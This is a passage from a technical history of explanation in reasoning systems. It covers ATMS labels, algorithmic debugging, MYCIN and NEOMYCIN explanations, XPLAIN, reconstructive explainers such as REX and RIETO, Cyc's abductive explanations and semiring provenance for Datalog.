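For J4, the premises reach(a,b) and f2 have one set each, {f1} and {f2}, so the only candidate is {f1,f2}. J3 contributes {f3}. The ATMS pools the candidates from all the justifications, deletes any set that contains another set in the pool, and then updates the nodes that depend on this one. The label therefore contains only minimal supports, whereas why-provenance also includes non-minimal ones. With the fourth link from c back to a, the label of reach(a,c) would still contain only two of the five supports.

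Withdrawing f3 now requires no relabelling. To find out whether reach(a,c) holds on f1 and f2 alone, the ATMS checks whether its label includes a subset of {f1,f2}, which it does. Circular justifications need no special treatment either. In the example with point d, the label of reach(a,d) is {f3,f4} and {f1,f2,f4}. Following the circle back to reach(a,c) adds f5 to each set, but the resulting sets contain {f3} or {f1,f2}, so the ATMS deletes them and the label of reach(a,c) doesn't change.

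The ATMS finds contradictory sets of assumptions by computing the label of a special node that stands for falsity, as it would for any other node. The problem solver reports each contradiction as a justification for this node, and de Kleer calls the sets in its label nogoods. Suppose a map shows that only one road leaves a, so f1 and f3 cannot both be correct. The set {f1,f3} becomes a nogood, and the ATMS deletes every set that contains it from every label. A sentence that needs both links, such as one stating that a traveller at a has a choice of roads, ends up with an empty label. But reach(a,c) keeps both its sets because neither contains the nogood, and the user can see that it holds with f3 alone or f1 and f2 together, whichever link is wrong.

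One of de Kleer's own examples uses both kinds of deletion. Its assumptions are A to E, and {A,B,E} is a nogood. The equation x + y = 1 has the label {A,B} and {B,C,D}, and x = 1 has the label {A,C} and {D,E}. The problem solver infers from them that y = 0, which gives four unions:

| Union | What the ATMS does with it |
|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | keeps it |
| {A,B,D,E} | deletes it, because it contains the nogood {A,B,E} |
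| {A,B,C,D} | deletes it, because it contains {A,B,C} |
| {B,C,D,E} | keeps it |

### The cost of keeping every label

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the three links give 8 sets and 1,000 assumptions would give far more than any computer could list. De Kleer still considered 1,000 assumptions practical, because the ATMS builds only the sets that the justifications require. He argued that it is hard to construct a problem that makes the ATMS consider all 2ⁿ sets, unless the problem takes about that much work to set up or has that many solutions.

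Labels can become unmanageable long before they reach that limit, though. Suppose a road forks into two branches that meet again after two links each, and this happens ten times in a row, for a total of 40 links. A traveller makes ten two-way choices, so the sentence "the start reaches the end" has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal supports, and the ATMS stores all of them in one label. With 20 forks and 80 links, the label has more than a million sets. Doyle's TMS would store only two justifications for the same sentence, one for each branch of the last fork. The other combinations are implicit in the justifications further back, and a program can work them out on request.

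Much of de Kleer's paper is about speeding up the set operations. His program represents each set as a string of bits, so that the hardware can take unions and test for subsets quickly, and it handles contradictions between pairs of assumptions separately because such contradictions are common. It also discards assumptions that no longer matter, typically 30% of them.

Deleting a justification is harder than dropping an assumption. If the justification helped to produce a nogood, the ATMS has to withdraw that nogood, restore any larger nogoods that the withdrawn one had made redundant, and possibly revise every label. De Kleer advises designers to give any doubtful justification an extra assumption that represents it. For example, if R2 is in doubt, the designer can add an assumption r2 to every firing of R2. The label of reach(a,c) then becomes {f3} and {f1,f2,r2}, and the system can give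 up R2 by declaring {r2} a nogood. This works only if the designer foresaw that someone might question R2.

### Reasons without a history

A justification records which premises led to which conclusion, and a system can follow these records back to the input facts to produce a proof tree. But neither type of TMS preserves the order of events. De Kleer points out that labels do not depend at all on the order in which assumptions and justifications arrive. For example, the label {f3}, {f1,f2} is the same whether the engine first derived reach(a,c) directly or through b.

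Doyle's current supporting justification depends on order, but it can still mislead anyone who reads it as a history of the run. Suppose f3 was correct after all, and the problem solver restores it. J3 is valid again, but reach(a,c) is already in with J4 as its support, so the TMS leaves that support unchanged. The store holds the same sentences as before the withdrawal, but the answer to "why reach(a,c)?" has changed from f3 to f1 and f2. The new answer is sound, but it reflects the latest relabelling rather than how the sentence first came in.

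The TMS also does not check the justifications it receives from the problem solver. De Kleer calls a label sound if the node follows from each set in the label by the recorded justifications, which is a weaker condition than following by the rules. If the faulty engine described earlier reports its derivation of reach(b,b), the TMS records the justification and labels the conclusion "in". Each of de Kleer's justifications includes an informant field, where the problem solver can describe the inference, but this field does not affect the labels.

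A conventional truth maintenance system (TMS) has no record of a rule firing that the problem solver never attempted. De Kleer gives an example in which the problem solver assumes that x and y are both 1 and computes z from them. It then finds a contradiction with a third assumption and stops before computing r, which, like z, depends on x and y. When the problem solver later returns to x = 1 and y = 1 without the third assumption, the TMS restores z from its records. It cannot restore r, and nothing in the records shows that r is missing. De Kleer attributes this to the separation between the two components, since a problem solver may act on the current beliefs without reporting its decisions to the TMS. He proposes that it report all of them.

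### Asking a person which sentence is false

A TMS can work out what follows from giving up f3, but somebody first has to discover that f3 is wrong. Shapiro (1982), in *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis*, proposed a way to find such faults in Prolog programs by asking a person a series of questions, and he developed the method in his Yale thesis, *Algorithmic program debugging* (1982). TEIRESIAS had also led an expert back from a wrong conclusion, but Shapiro's method is certain to end at a fault if the answers are correct and the interpreter works properly. Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, describe a version that goes like this:

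1. The user reports a false conclusion. The debugger repeats the computation, builds a tree of the steps that led to the conclusion, and marks the root false.
2. The debugger picks a node that it has not asked about and asks the user whether its sentence is true.
3. If the sentence is true, the debugger discards that node and everything below it. If the sentence is false, it keeps only that node and what is below it.
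4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one node is left, and reports the rule that produced it.

Every finite proof tree with a false root contains a false sentence with no false premises. A search that starts at the root and keeps moving down to a false premise will find one, because the tree is finite and the search can stop only when no premise is false. If the sentence it finds is an input fact, the fact is wrong. Otherwise the rule that derived it is wrong, since a correct rule cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

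Suppose a programmer copies R2 and swaps the arguments of link by mistake:

```
R2*   reach(x,z)  if  reach(x,y) and link(z,y)
```

With the three links, R1 and R2\* produce the three correct reach sentences and three false ones: reach(a,a), reach(b,b) and reach(b,a). The user knows that no link leads into a and reports reach(b,a). Its shallowest proof tree is:

```
reach(b,a)                false
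   |  by R2*
   +-- reach(b,c)         true
   |      |  by R1
   |      +-- link(b,c)   f2
   |
   +-- link(a,c)          f3
```

If the user has already checked the links, the debugger only has to ask whether reach(b,c) is true. The user answers yes, and the debugger reports R2\*.

The false sentence has another proof tree, in which R2\* derives reach(b,b) from reach(b,c) and f2, and then reach(b,a) from reach(b,b) and f1. If the debugger builds this tree, it asks about reach(b,b), which is false, and then about reach(b,c), which is true. It reports the firing that produced reach(b,b), not the one at the root, because the root firing had a false premise.

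Either tree leads to R2\*, so the debugger does not need a record of which one the original run followed. Any proof tree of a false sentence, even a reconstructed one, contains a fault. This was not true in MYCIN, where a rule that gives strongly suggestive evidence (.8) for its conclusion can be correct even when its premises are true and its conclusion is false. TEIRESIAS therefore had to ask the expert about the rules as well as the conclusions, and it had to cite the rules that had actually fired.

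The method can still miss faults, because it looks only for the cause of a false conclusion. Suppose R2 is correct again but f3 is a typing error. The conclusion reach(a,c) is still true by way of b, so the user has nothing to report. Even if reach(a,c) appears in the proof of a false sentence, the user will confirm it, and the debugger will discard the part of the tree that contains f3. It will find a fault elsewhere, and the typing error will stay in the data.

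### Halving the tree

The order of the questions does not affect whether the debugger finds a fault, but it can greatly affect how many the user has to answer. Shapiro's simplest strategy, single stepping, starts at the leaves of the derivation and works upwards. For example, a chain might have 16 derived sentences, each following from the one before and from input facts that the user trusts, with the last known to be false. If the fault lies in the final step, the user has to answer questions about all 15 earlier sentences first.

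Shapiro's other strategy, divide-and-query, picks the node whose subtree contains as close to half of the remaining nodes as possible. In the 16-sentence chain, the debugger first asks whether the eighth sentence is true. If it is, the fault is in sentences 9 to 16, and if not, the fault is in sentences 1 to 8. Each further answer halves the remaining sentences, from eight to four, two and one, so the debugger always finishes after four questions, and it would need ten for a chain of 1,024 sentences.

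Divide-and-query saves fewer questions when the tree is bushy. If a false conclusion follows by one rule from 15 premises, each of them a leaf, no subtree contains close to half of the tree, and each "yes" removes only one node. Even so, the method does well in practice. *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (2011) compares eleven strategies on a set of benchmark programs and ranks Shapiro's original version third, behind two refinements of it, and single stepping last. The ranking does not account for some questions being harder to answer than others. Caballero and colleagues report that many debuggers also accept "don't know" as an answer.

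Diagnosing a missing conclusion requires a different tree, because a sentence that the program failed to derive has no proof. With R2\* in place and f3 deleted, the program can no longer derive reach(a,c), although a reaches c through b. Each node of the debugging tree now contains all the answers to a question, such as every place that a reaches, and the user judges whether the list is complete. The diagnosis is also less precise, because the debugger can report only that the rules for reach together fail to cover a case. The programmer must then choose between correcting R2\* and adding a rule.

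Caballero and colleagues concluded in 2017 that algorithmic debugging had still not moved from universities to industry. One obstacle is building the tree. Some debuggers rewrite the program so that every computation also returns its own tree, which usually makes the program much slower and greatly increases its memory use. The method also requires the user to know the right answer to every question about the intermediate results.

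The debugger does not record that knowledge. Suppose the links are buses again, and the passenger who has to arrive before midnight reports that reach(a,c) is false. With f3 gone, the proof goes through b. The passenger agrees that both buses run, and the debugger correctly identifies R2 as the faulty rule. But it asked only yes-or-no questions, so the session does not include the timetable that makes R2 fail. A TMS would not record the timetable either, because it would hold R2 as a premise, with a justification that lists no reasons.

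## What an accurate trace leaves out, and two remedies, 1979–2005

The bus timetable belongs to the rationale for R2, and MYCIN stored no rationales for its rules either. William Clancey encountered this gap when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The US Office of Naval Research funded his study of the problem from March 1979. MYCIN already diagnosed well and explained its steps, so Clancey thought he was only putting its explanation program to a new use. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) calls it "completely surprising" how little that program could do for a student.

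Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example from a case of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules, each showing what the one before it is for:

- Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
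- Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: if the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be E. coli (.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (.1).

These answers are faithful, because MYCIN is pursuing these goals. When the doctor answers no, it uses Rules 343 and 395 to conclude that the patient has had no steroids, so Rule 543 fails. But the student still doesn't know why steroids point to E. coli, or why MYCIN is considering steroids now rather than later. Davis had already acknowledged that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer either kind of WHY question.

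### What surrounds the steroids rule

Clancey set out the missing knowledge as layers above and below Rule 543:

```
strategy    consider factors that widen the range of diagnoses
structure   in bacterial meningitis, weak defences suggest
            unusual organisms
rule        if steroids, then gram-negative rods
support     steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that
            normally live in the body can cause an infection
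```

MYCIN had only the rule. Support knowledge is the rule rationale, which here is an argument about causes.

Structural knowledge consists of the classifications that connect one rule to others. Taking steroids is one cause of immunosuppression, which is one way of being a compromised host. The three organisms in the conclusion are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules do not even include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

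Strategic knowledge is the plan for deciding which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. A strategy such as "consider the unusual causes" can apply to any disease, and structural knowledge supplies the unusual causes of a particular disease.

The classifications also help explain the first two rules in the dialogue. Rules 343 and 395 seem to be there mainly to save questions, because if a patient does not have the general condition, there is no need to ask about its specific causes. A student who sees them in the same format as Rule 543 could easily mistake them for medical findings.

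### The chain behind the tetracycline rule

Another of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight years old. Clancey expands it like this:

```
tetracycline in a young child
  → the drug binds in growing bones
  → the teeth discolour
  → an undesirable change to the body
  → do not give tetracycline
```

None of the intermediate steps appears in MYCIN, and Clancey found that the experts had not reasoned through them in writing the rule. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. The intermediate steps are the same for every child, so nobody needs to go through them each time, and even a perfect trace of an expert's thinking might lack them.

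The steps matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect a child's teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN, like a doctor who has only the rule, cannot determine when an exception is reasonable.

It is not obvious how much of the causal chain an explanation should include, because someone can always ask for the cause behind a cause. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon leads to chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a pattern they already know. Most of the rules against giving a drug are meant to prevent some undesirable change in the body. With tetracycline the change is black teeth, and few people need to be told why that is undesirable.

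People can be satisfied by an explanation that is false. Medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has since discredited this explanation, but the rule is still useful, and so is the phrase as a memory aid.

Clancey thinks causal rules need an argument to justify them, but for many other rules it is enough to name the kind of reason. For example, a rule that a male patient is not pregnant rests on common knowledge, and a rule that identifies a bacterium by its shape and staining rests on the properties of its class.

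### Clauses that save questions, and rules in numeric order

Rule 535 requires that the patient has meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is older than 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. It then gives evidence for Diplococcus pneumoniae (.3) and E. coli (.2).

MYCIN stores these five clauses in the same way, though they do different jobs. The first three set the context in which the rule is worth trying. The fourth, about age, is a screening clause, which stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The fifth is the medical evidence. If the patient is a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, the rule fails, and when the doctor asks why, MYCIN can correctly answer that the patient is not over 17. The doctor may conclude that alcohol does not expose teenagers to this infection, which nobody who wrote the rule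 believed. Clancey remarks that the link between age and alcoholism is not true by definition and ought to carry a certainty factor.

To show what a better explanation would need, he wrote a program that worked on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. A person first had to specify which clauses were there for context or screening. The program removed those, which left a single clause in most rules, and related what remained to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. The reader had to supply the rest, including that Diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

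The order of MYCIN's questions is harder to explain. In one consultation it asks about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two illnesses of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. There is no plan behind this sequence, though a student would naturally look for one. MYCIN was working through a group of rules numbered from 511 to 578, and it tries the rules for a goal in numeric order, which is the order in which people entered them. In a 1981 report, Clancey called that order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543.

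The order of the clauses within a rule is different, because the people who wrote the rule chose it. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacteria, so MYCIN determines whether there is meningitis before it determines what kind. Clancey drew the whole tree of goals and showed that MYCIN works from the general to the particular: whether there is an infection, then which one, then whether it is bacterial, then which bacteria. This is a sensible strategy that a student could learn, but it exists only as a side effect of clause order. The trace records both orders accurately but doesn't show that people planned only one of them.

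Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, in which the strategy is explicit. One strategic rule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the causes classified as unusual, finds the gram-negative rods, and determines that a low white blood cell count would be relevant to them. Before asking about the count, it asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a doctor would. Because the strategic rule prompts the question, NEOMYCIN can cite it as a faithful answer to "why this question now?" Converting the rules took many hours of work with their original authors, who had to help work out what their own clauses were for.

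Clancey argues against adding the causal steps to the rules and having the system reason through them, because a diagnosis often cannot proceed that way. A doctor usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body and tends to infer it from the diagnosis afterwards. The knowledge that makes a rule understandable may be no use for running it, so the designers of explanation programs had to store that knowledge outside the rules.

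### Deriving the program from its reasons

William Swartout worked at MIT on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommends doses of the heart drug digitalis. In *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) argues that translating code or a trace into English can describe what a program did but cannot justify it unless the programmer has written the justification in advance. A programmer needs the reason for a piece of code while writing it, but the finished code runs without it.

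The remedy in Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, is to let a computer write the consulting program and keep a record of how it did so. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, list the parts of the system as a domain model, a set of domain principles, an automatic programmer, a tree that records the programmer's work and a translator that turns it into English. Low potassium in the blood, which makes digitalis more dangerous, shows in simplified form how they fit together:

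1. The domain model holds facts about causes. Low potassium makes the heart more likely to produce extra beats of its own, and so does digitalis. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
2. A domain principle describes how to anticipate the toxic effects of a drug. If some finding causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes, check the patient for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present. The principle mentions neither digitalis nor potassium.
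3. The automatic programmer starts with the abstract goal of giving digitalis and breaks it down into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It looks in the domain model for a drug, a finding and a danger that fit the principle, and it finds digitalis, low potassium and fibrillation.
4. It writes code that asks for the potassium level and reduces the dose if the level is low. In the tree, it records this code below the goal that the code serves.
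5. A doctor who uses the finished program is asked for the potassium level and wants to know why. The translator finds the code in the tree, follows it up to the goal and the principle, and explains that low potassium and digitalis increase the same danger, so the program lowers the dose.

Step 3 resembles the firing of a rule, but it produces a rule. The tree therefore records a justification for each rule in the program, as a proof tree does for a derived sentence. In KnowledgeWorks, an author could change a rule and forget to update the attached text. XPLAIN produces the code and its justification from the same derivation, so they agree as long as nobody edits the code by hand.

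XPLAIN's justifications go no deeper than the domain model and principles that people wrote. If doctors know only that two things tend to occur together, the model can include that correlation, but XPLAIN can't explain it. Swartout used the system to rebuild major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and judged its explanations superior. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls them excellent but best suited to the knowledge engineer, the person who builds and maintains an expert system.

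Doctors and students may want less detail. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, report that users seldom used MYCIN's option of adding a number to WHY, because they had to decide for themselves how much detail to ask for. Their own prototype stores causal chains and gives each concept a complexity score. One chain explains how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones:

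| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity |
|---|---|
| hyperparathyroidism | 3 |
| elevated cyclic-AMP | 9 |
| increased osteoclast activity | 8 |
| bone breakdown | 6 |
| hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 |
| increased urinary calcium | 7 |
| calcium-based kidney stones | 2 |
| kidney stones | 1 |

The program always mentions the two ends of the chain. Between them, it mentions concepts whose complexity is between the user's level of expertise and two points above it, inclusive. For a user at level 3, the range is 3 to 5, which includes only hypercalcemia, so the program explains that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, which causes kidney stones. If the user asks for more detail, the range becomes 3 to 7 and the program adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. Each concept also has an importance score, which can bring it in regardless of complexity. The short version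 skips steps without inventing any, so it can be as faithful as the long one.

Swartout's approach continued in the Explainable Expert Systems project (EES). According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, developers who use EES write down the definitions of terms, the facts of the field and the knowledge of how to reason about it, and EES compiles the working rules from these. EES also uses this knowledge to give explanations that are more abstract than the rules. The program that Moore and Swartout (1989) describe in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* also records the goal of its explanation, the plan for achieving it and the assumptions made about the user. If the user misunderstands, the program can consult this record and elaborate on the point that caused the trouble.

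Barzilay and colleagues found that expert system developers were not eager to adopt EES. Developers have to write abstract knowledge that isn't needed to get answers, and experts in a field also have to be experts in communicating it. EES also offers little to the owner of a system that already has handwritten rules.

### Building a new argument after the run

Michael Wick and William Thompson left the expert system as it was and built a separate program to explain its conclusions. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they treat explaining as a complex problem in its own right and argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Wick compares this to human experts, who remember only parts of how they solved a problem and, when asked, fill the gaps with other knowledge, for example from textbooks. He suggests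 that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good.

Their prototype, REX, works in stages, which Lacave and Diez describe as follows:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which of the clues to pass on.
3. The explainer, which has its own knowledge of the field, looks for an argument that leads from the data to the conclusion and accounts for the clues it received.
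4. Another module puts the argument into English.

The filter determines how much of the original reasoning REX may ignore. REX has to follow that reasoning closely when the filter lets most of the clues through, but can choose almost any route to the same conclusion when very few get through.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, took the idea to its limit with RIETO, a program that doesn't use the trace at all. RIETO explains plans for making metal parts on a lathe, a machine that spins the metal against a cutting tool. Each plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed and feed for each. RIETO needs only the task description, the finished plan and the knowledge base, so it can explain a plan written by a person just as well as one generated by a computer.

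The knowledge base holds each rule in formal notation alongside the sentence it came from, usually with a link to its source and sometimes to a reason for believing it.Kühn and Birk require an explanation to be sound. It must also leave out the sentence it explains and anything that the derivation can do without. For a question about the plan, RIETO cites a single general rule. In the published session, the user selects the cutting insert for the second cut and asks why its size is 15. RIETO chooses its answer in four steps:

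1. It collects every rule and recommendation that bears on insert size, including those that favour some other size.
2. It keeps those whose conditions it can prove from the description of the task.
3. It keeps those whose conclusions agree with the plan. If a rule also restricts other values, such as the feed, these must agree too.
4. It picks the one that fits the case most specifically.

The answer is a recommendation to use a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The user can then ask why, and RIETO prints the reason stored with the recommendation. When the user asks for the source, RIETO gives the title of a textbook on lathing. The session does not show whether the planning program used this recommendation when it chose the insert.

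RIETO's answer can also contradict the plan. If no rule passes step 3, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that favour another. The user can propose an alternative, for example by asking why the cutting speed is 500 and not 800. RIETO then sorts the relevant rules into those that support only the plan, those that support only the alternative and those that support both. If all the arguments favour the alternative, it reports that the alternative is better. MYCIN's HOW could not give such an answer, because it only reported the reasoning that had led to the conclusion.

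Barzilay and colleagues object that REX has to derive the conclusion from the data a second time, which duplicates much of the expert system's work. Developers have to write and maintain two bodies of knowledge about the same field, and these may become inconsistent. RIETO avoids part of this duplication by sharing one knowledge base with the planner, but an error in a shared rule can then end up in both the plan and its explanation.

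### A correct conclusion from a bad rule

Wallis and Shortliffe require that explanations "adequately represent the reasoning processes of the program". XPLAIN meets a similar standard by taking its justifications from the record of how the program was written. A reconstructed explanation need not meet that standard, and Kühn and Birk ask whether theirs deceives the user.

Kühn and Birk's answer depends on who is asking. Developers want to know whether the system works correctly, and Kühn and Birk agree that only the trace can show them that. End users want to know whether the proposed solution is good, and a trace may not suit them because the program's steps were designed for efficient computation. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, likewise consider the usual trace far more suitable for knowledge engineers than for end users. Kühn and Birk add that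 an explainer concentrates on one part of a solution and can use everything known about it, whereas the problem solver may have had to ignore some of that knowledge to find a solution at all. They therefore think it reasonable to assume that the explainer's preferred answer is better than the problem solver's, but they report no test of this.

Suppose the tetracycline rule used weight as a stand-in for age and read "if the patient weighs less than 30 kilograms, do not prescribe tetracycline". For a six-year-old patient who weighs 20 kilograms, the program would correctly rule out tetracycline, but it would be using a bad rule.

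A faithful explanation cites the child's weight. A knowledgeable doctor will recognize that weight is irrelevant and report the rule. Because the trace contains only the bad rule, a less knowledgeable doctor may find the argument weak, overrule the program and prescribe the drug, which will damage the child's teeth.

A reconstructive explainer with good medical knowledge would cite the child's age and the drug's effect on growing teeth. This is a sound argument for the right conclusion, and the doctor is more likely to accept it, so this case favors Kühn and Birk's position.

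The next patient is seven years old and weighs 35 kilograms. The rule does not fire, and the program recommends tetracycline. The doctor has just read an explanation based on age, so she has good reason to think the program checks it. Another explanation may well reveal the mistake, because the explainer will find an argument against the drug and none in favour, but she may see no need to ask for one. Kühn and Birk hope that RIETO will let users judge the whole system's competence realistically. In this case the explanation accurately reflected the explainer's knowledge but misled the doctor about how the program chose its drugs.

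So end users and maintainers don't always need different explanations. A doctor who uses a program only once may need only a good argument about her patient, but one who uses it every day is also learning when to rely on it, so she needs to know which rules it applies. She is also the person most likely to notice a bad rule, if the program shows it to her.

XPLAIN's automatic programmer could produce the weight rule only if the domain model contained a false claim, for instance that low weight makes the drug settle in the bones. The justification would include that claim, and a doctor could reject it. But a false mechanism can sound better than a bare rule. Students who accepted that bacteria eat glucose did so because the story made sense.

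REX might also expose the bad rule if its filter let through the clue that the program had used the patient's weight. The explainer would then have to connect weight with tetracycline, and its failure to do so would be a warning. Wick suggests something similar for rules learned from experience, where trying to justify a rule's use may reveal exceptions that the learning program missed. This check works only if the explainer tries to justify the rule itself. If it can justify the conclusion by any route, it will use the child's age and find nothing wrong.

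Opinion among researchers moved towards treating explanation as a separate task. Wick recalls heated arguments over the idea at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but most participants at a 1993 workshop supported it. They concluded that, for "some classes of user", an explainer can do without the expert system's method, a limit that made some allowance for fidelity.

Barzilay and colleagues tried to produce readable explanations without a second round of reasoning. Their example is the Security Assistant, an expert system that recommends ways to protect computer systems. Its rules use complicated relations, one of which links a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so and the kinds of damage that would defeat it. For explanations, a communication specialist designs a simpler vocabulary in which a defence just prevents a kind of damage. As the expert system reasons,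 it fills in a graph in these simpler terms, and a text program turns the graph into English. In one explanation, certain measures stop illegal logins, which could have led to illegal access, then to modification of a data file and finally to its substitution.

Because the graph comes from the run itself, this explanation follows the reasoning more reliably than one from REX. But it still depends on the vocabulary. If the designer of a graph for the tetracycline rule had included a place for the patient's age but not for weight, the reader would not learn that the program had used weight.

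Few of these designs were used in working systems. Lacave and Diez found in 2004 that most expert systems at the time explained their conclusions even less well than MYCIN had.

### Rearranging a proof in English

Cyc, a logical reasoning system with a huge store of common-sense knowledge, was an exception. By 2005 it could explain a conclusion by reorganising the engine's own proof for the reader. During a run, Cyc recorded in memory the facts, rules and calculations behind each successful proof. It then reasoned about how best to present the proof and printed the result in English. Where it could, it let the user look up the outside source of a statement.

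This separates the order of the reasoning from the order of the explanation, as Wick and Thompson wanted, without a second search for an argument. If the weight rule had been part of the proof, it would be in the record from which Cyc builds the explanation. A record of successful proofs is less useful for explaining why a conclusion is missing, since MYCIN answered such questions using the rules that had failed.

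When Cyc cannot find a proof, it looks for an argument that would work if some missing pieces were true, and fills them in with plausible conjectures. This method is called abduction. Suppose that link(a,b) is the only link in the store and a user asks whether a reaches c. R1 gives reach(a,b), and R2 would give reach(a,c) if there were also a link from b to c. A system that works like Cyc could conjecture that link and provisionally answer yes. The explanation would be faithful, but the stored facts alone do not entail the answer. Cyc therefore lets the user confirm or deny each conjecture in the explanation. A user who knows that no road leads from b to c can deny the conjecture, which removes the only support for the answer.

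## Computing the derivations of a fact, 2001–2026

Cyc's explanations drew on the proofs its engine found during the run. Database researchers set out to account for every derivation of an answer, including those an engine discards. They call the origin of an answer its provenance. In *Why and Where* (2001), Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished why-provenance, the set of an answer's supports, from where-provenance, the place in the input from which a query copied a value.

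Much of the later theory concerns Datalog, which is simple enough to allow exact results. A basic Datalog program consists only of rules like R1 and R2, without certainty factors, actions or negation. A sentence is in the output exactly when it has a proof tree, so researchers can study all its derivations without reference to any particular engine. Provenance in this sense shows what entails a sentence, but not which derivation an engine used.

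### Multiplying premises and adding alternatives

In 2007, Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen showed that several types of provenance are the same calculation carried out with different values. Each input fact gets a symbol. The value of a firing is the product of the values of its premises, and the value of a derived sentence is the sum of the values of all the firings that conclude it. For the three links, this gives:

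```
reach(a,b) = f1
reach(b,c) = f2
reach(a,c) = f3 + reach(a,b)·f2 = f3 + f1·f2
```

Multiplication means that a derivation needs both facts, and addition means that either derivation is enough. To answer a more specific question, one replaces the symbols with suitable values:

| Question about reach(a,c) | Values | Meaning of + and · | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many proof trees does it have? | 1 for every fact | ordinary arithmetic | 1 + 1·1 = 2 |
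| Does it survive the deletion of f3? | 0 for f3 | ordinary algebra | f1·f2, so it does |
| Which facts occur in any derivation? | the set containing the fact itself | union for both | {f1,f2,f3} |
| How many minutes does the quickest route take? | f1 = 10, f2 = 20, f3 = 50 | minimum for +, sum for · | min(50, 10 + 20) = 30 |

The values must form a commutative semiring, meaning that order and grouping do not affect sums or products, multiplication distributes over addition, and 0 and 1 behave as they do for ordinary numbers. Subtraction is unnecessary. The engine can then compute the polynomial once, and substituting values later gives the same result as using them from the start.

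The third row of the table shows how much information a cruder type of provenance can lose. Database researchers call the set {f1,f2,f3} the lineage of reach(a,c). In *PUG*, Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018) recommend lineage for simple purposes, such as listing the web pages that an answer draws on, because it is easier to read and takes less computation. But a user who has only the lineage cannot tell that f3 alone is enough to derive reach(a,c), or that reach(a,c) could still be derived without f3.

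To get the supports from a polynomial, one turns each product into a set, ignoring how often a symbol occurs in it. The polynomial contains more information than the supports. Suppose two travellers set out from a, and a third rule describes where they can end up:

```
R3   pair(y,z)  if  reach(a,y) and reach(a,z)
```

The value of pair(c,c) is (f3 + f1·f2)², which expands to f3² + 2·f1·f2·f3 + f1²·f2². The fact pair(c,c) has four proof trees but only three supports. The middle term covers two trees because either traveller could be the one who goes through b.

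Rules can have symbols too. If r1 and r2 stand for the first two rules, the expression for reach(a,c) becomes r1·f3 + r1·r2·f1·f2. A passenger who does not trust R2 sets r2 to 0, which leaves r1·f3, so the conclusion depends entirely on the direct link.

### Proof trees that go round in circles

A fourth link, f4, from c back to a, makes the calculation endless. If p stands for f3 + f1·f2, the rules now give

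reach(a,c) = p + reach(a,c)·f4·p

because a traveller who has reached c can return to a and set out again. Substituting the right-hand side into itself over and over produces the infinite sum p + f4·p² + f4²·p³ + …, with one more lap of the circle in each term. The number of proof trees is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which has no finite value. The quickest route still takes 30 minutes, since extra laps only add time.

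There are still only five supports:

| Support | Shortest route that uses all these links |
|---|---|
| {f3} | a, c |
| {f1,f2} | a, b, c |
| {f3,f4} | a, c, a, c |
| {f1,f2,f4} | a, b, c, a, b, c |
| {f1,f2,f3,f4} | a, b, c, a, c |

The last three trees derive reach(a,c) from itself. Each still starts from input facts and proves its conclusion, unlike the circular argument about point d. But the traveller reaches c before using f4, so a user who sees {f3,f4} as the explanation may wrongly think that closing the road from c to a would make c unreachable from a.

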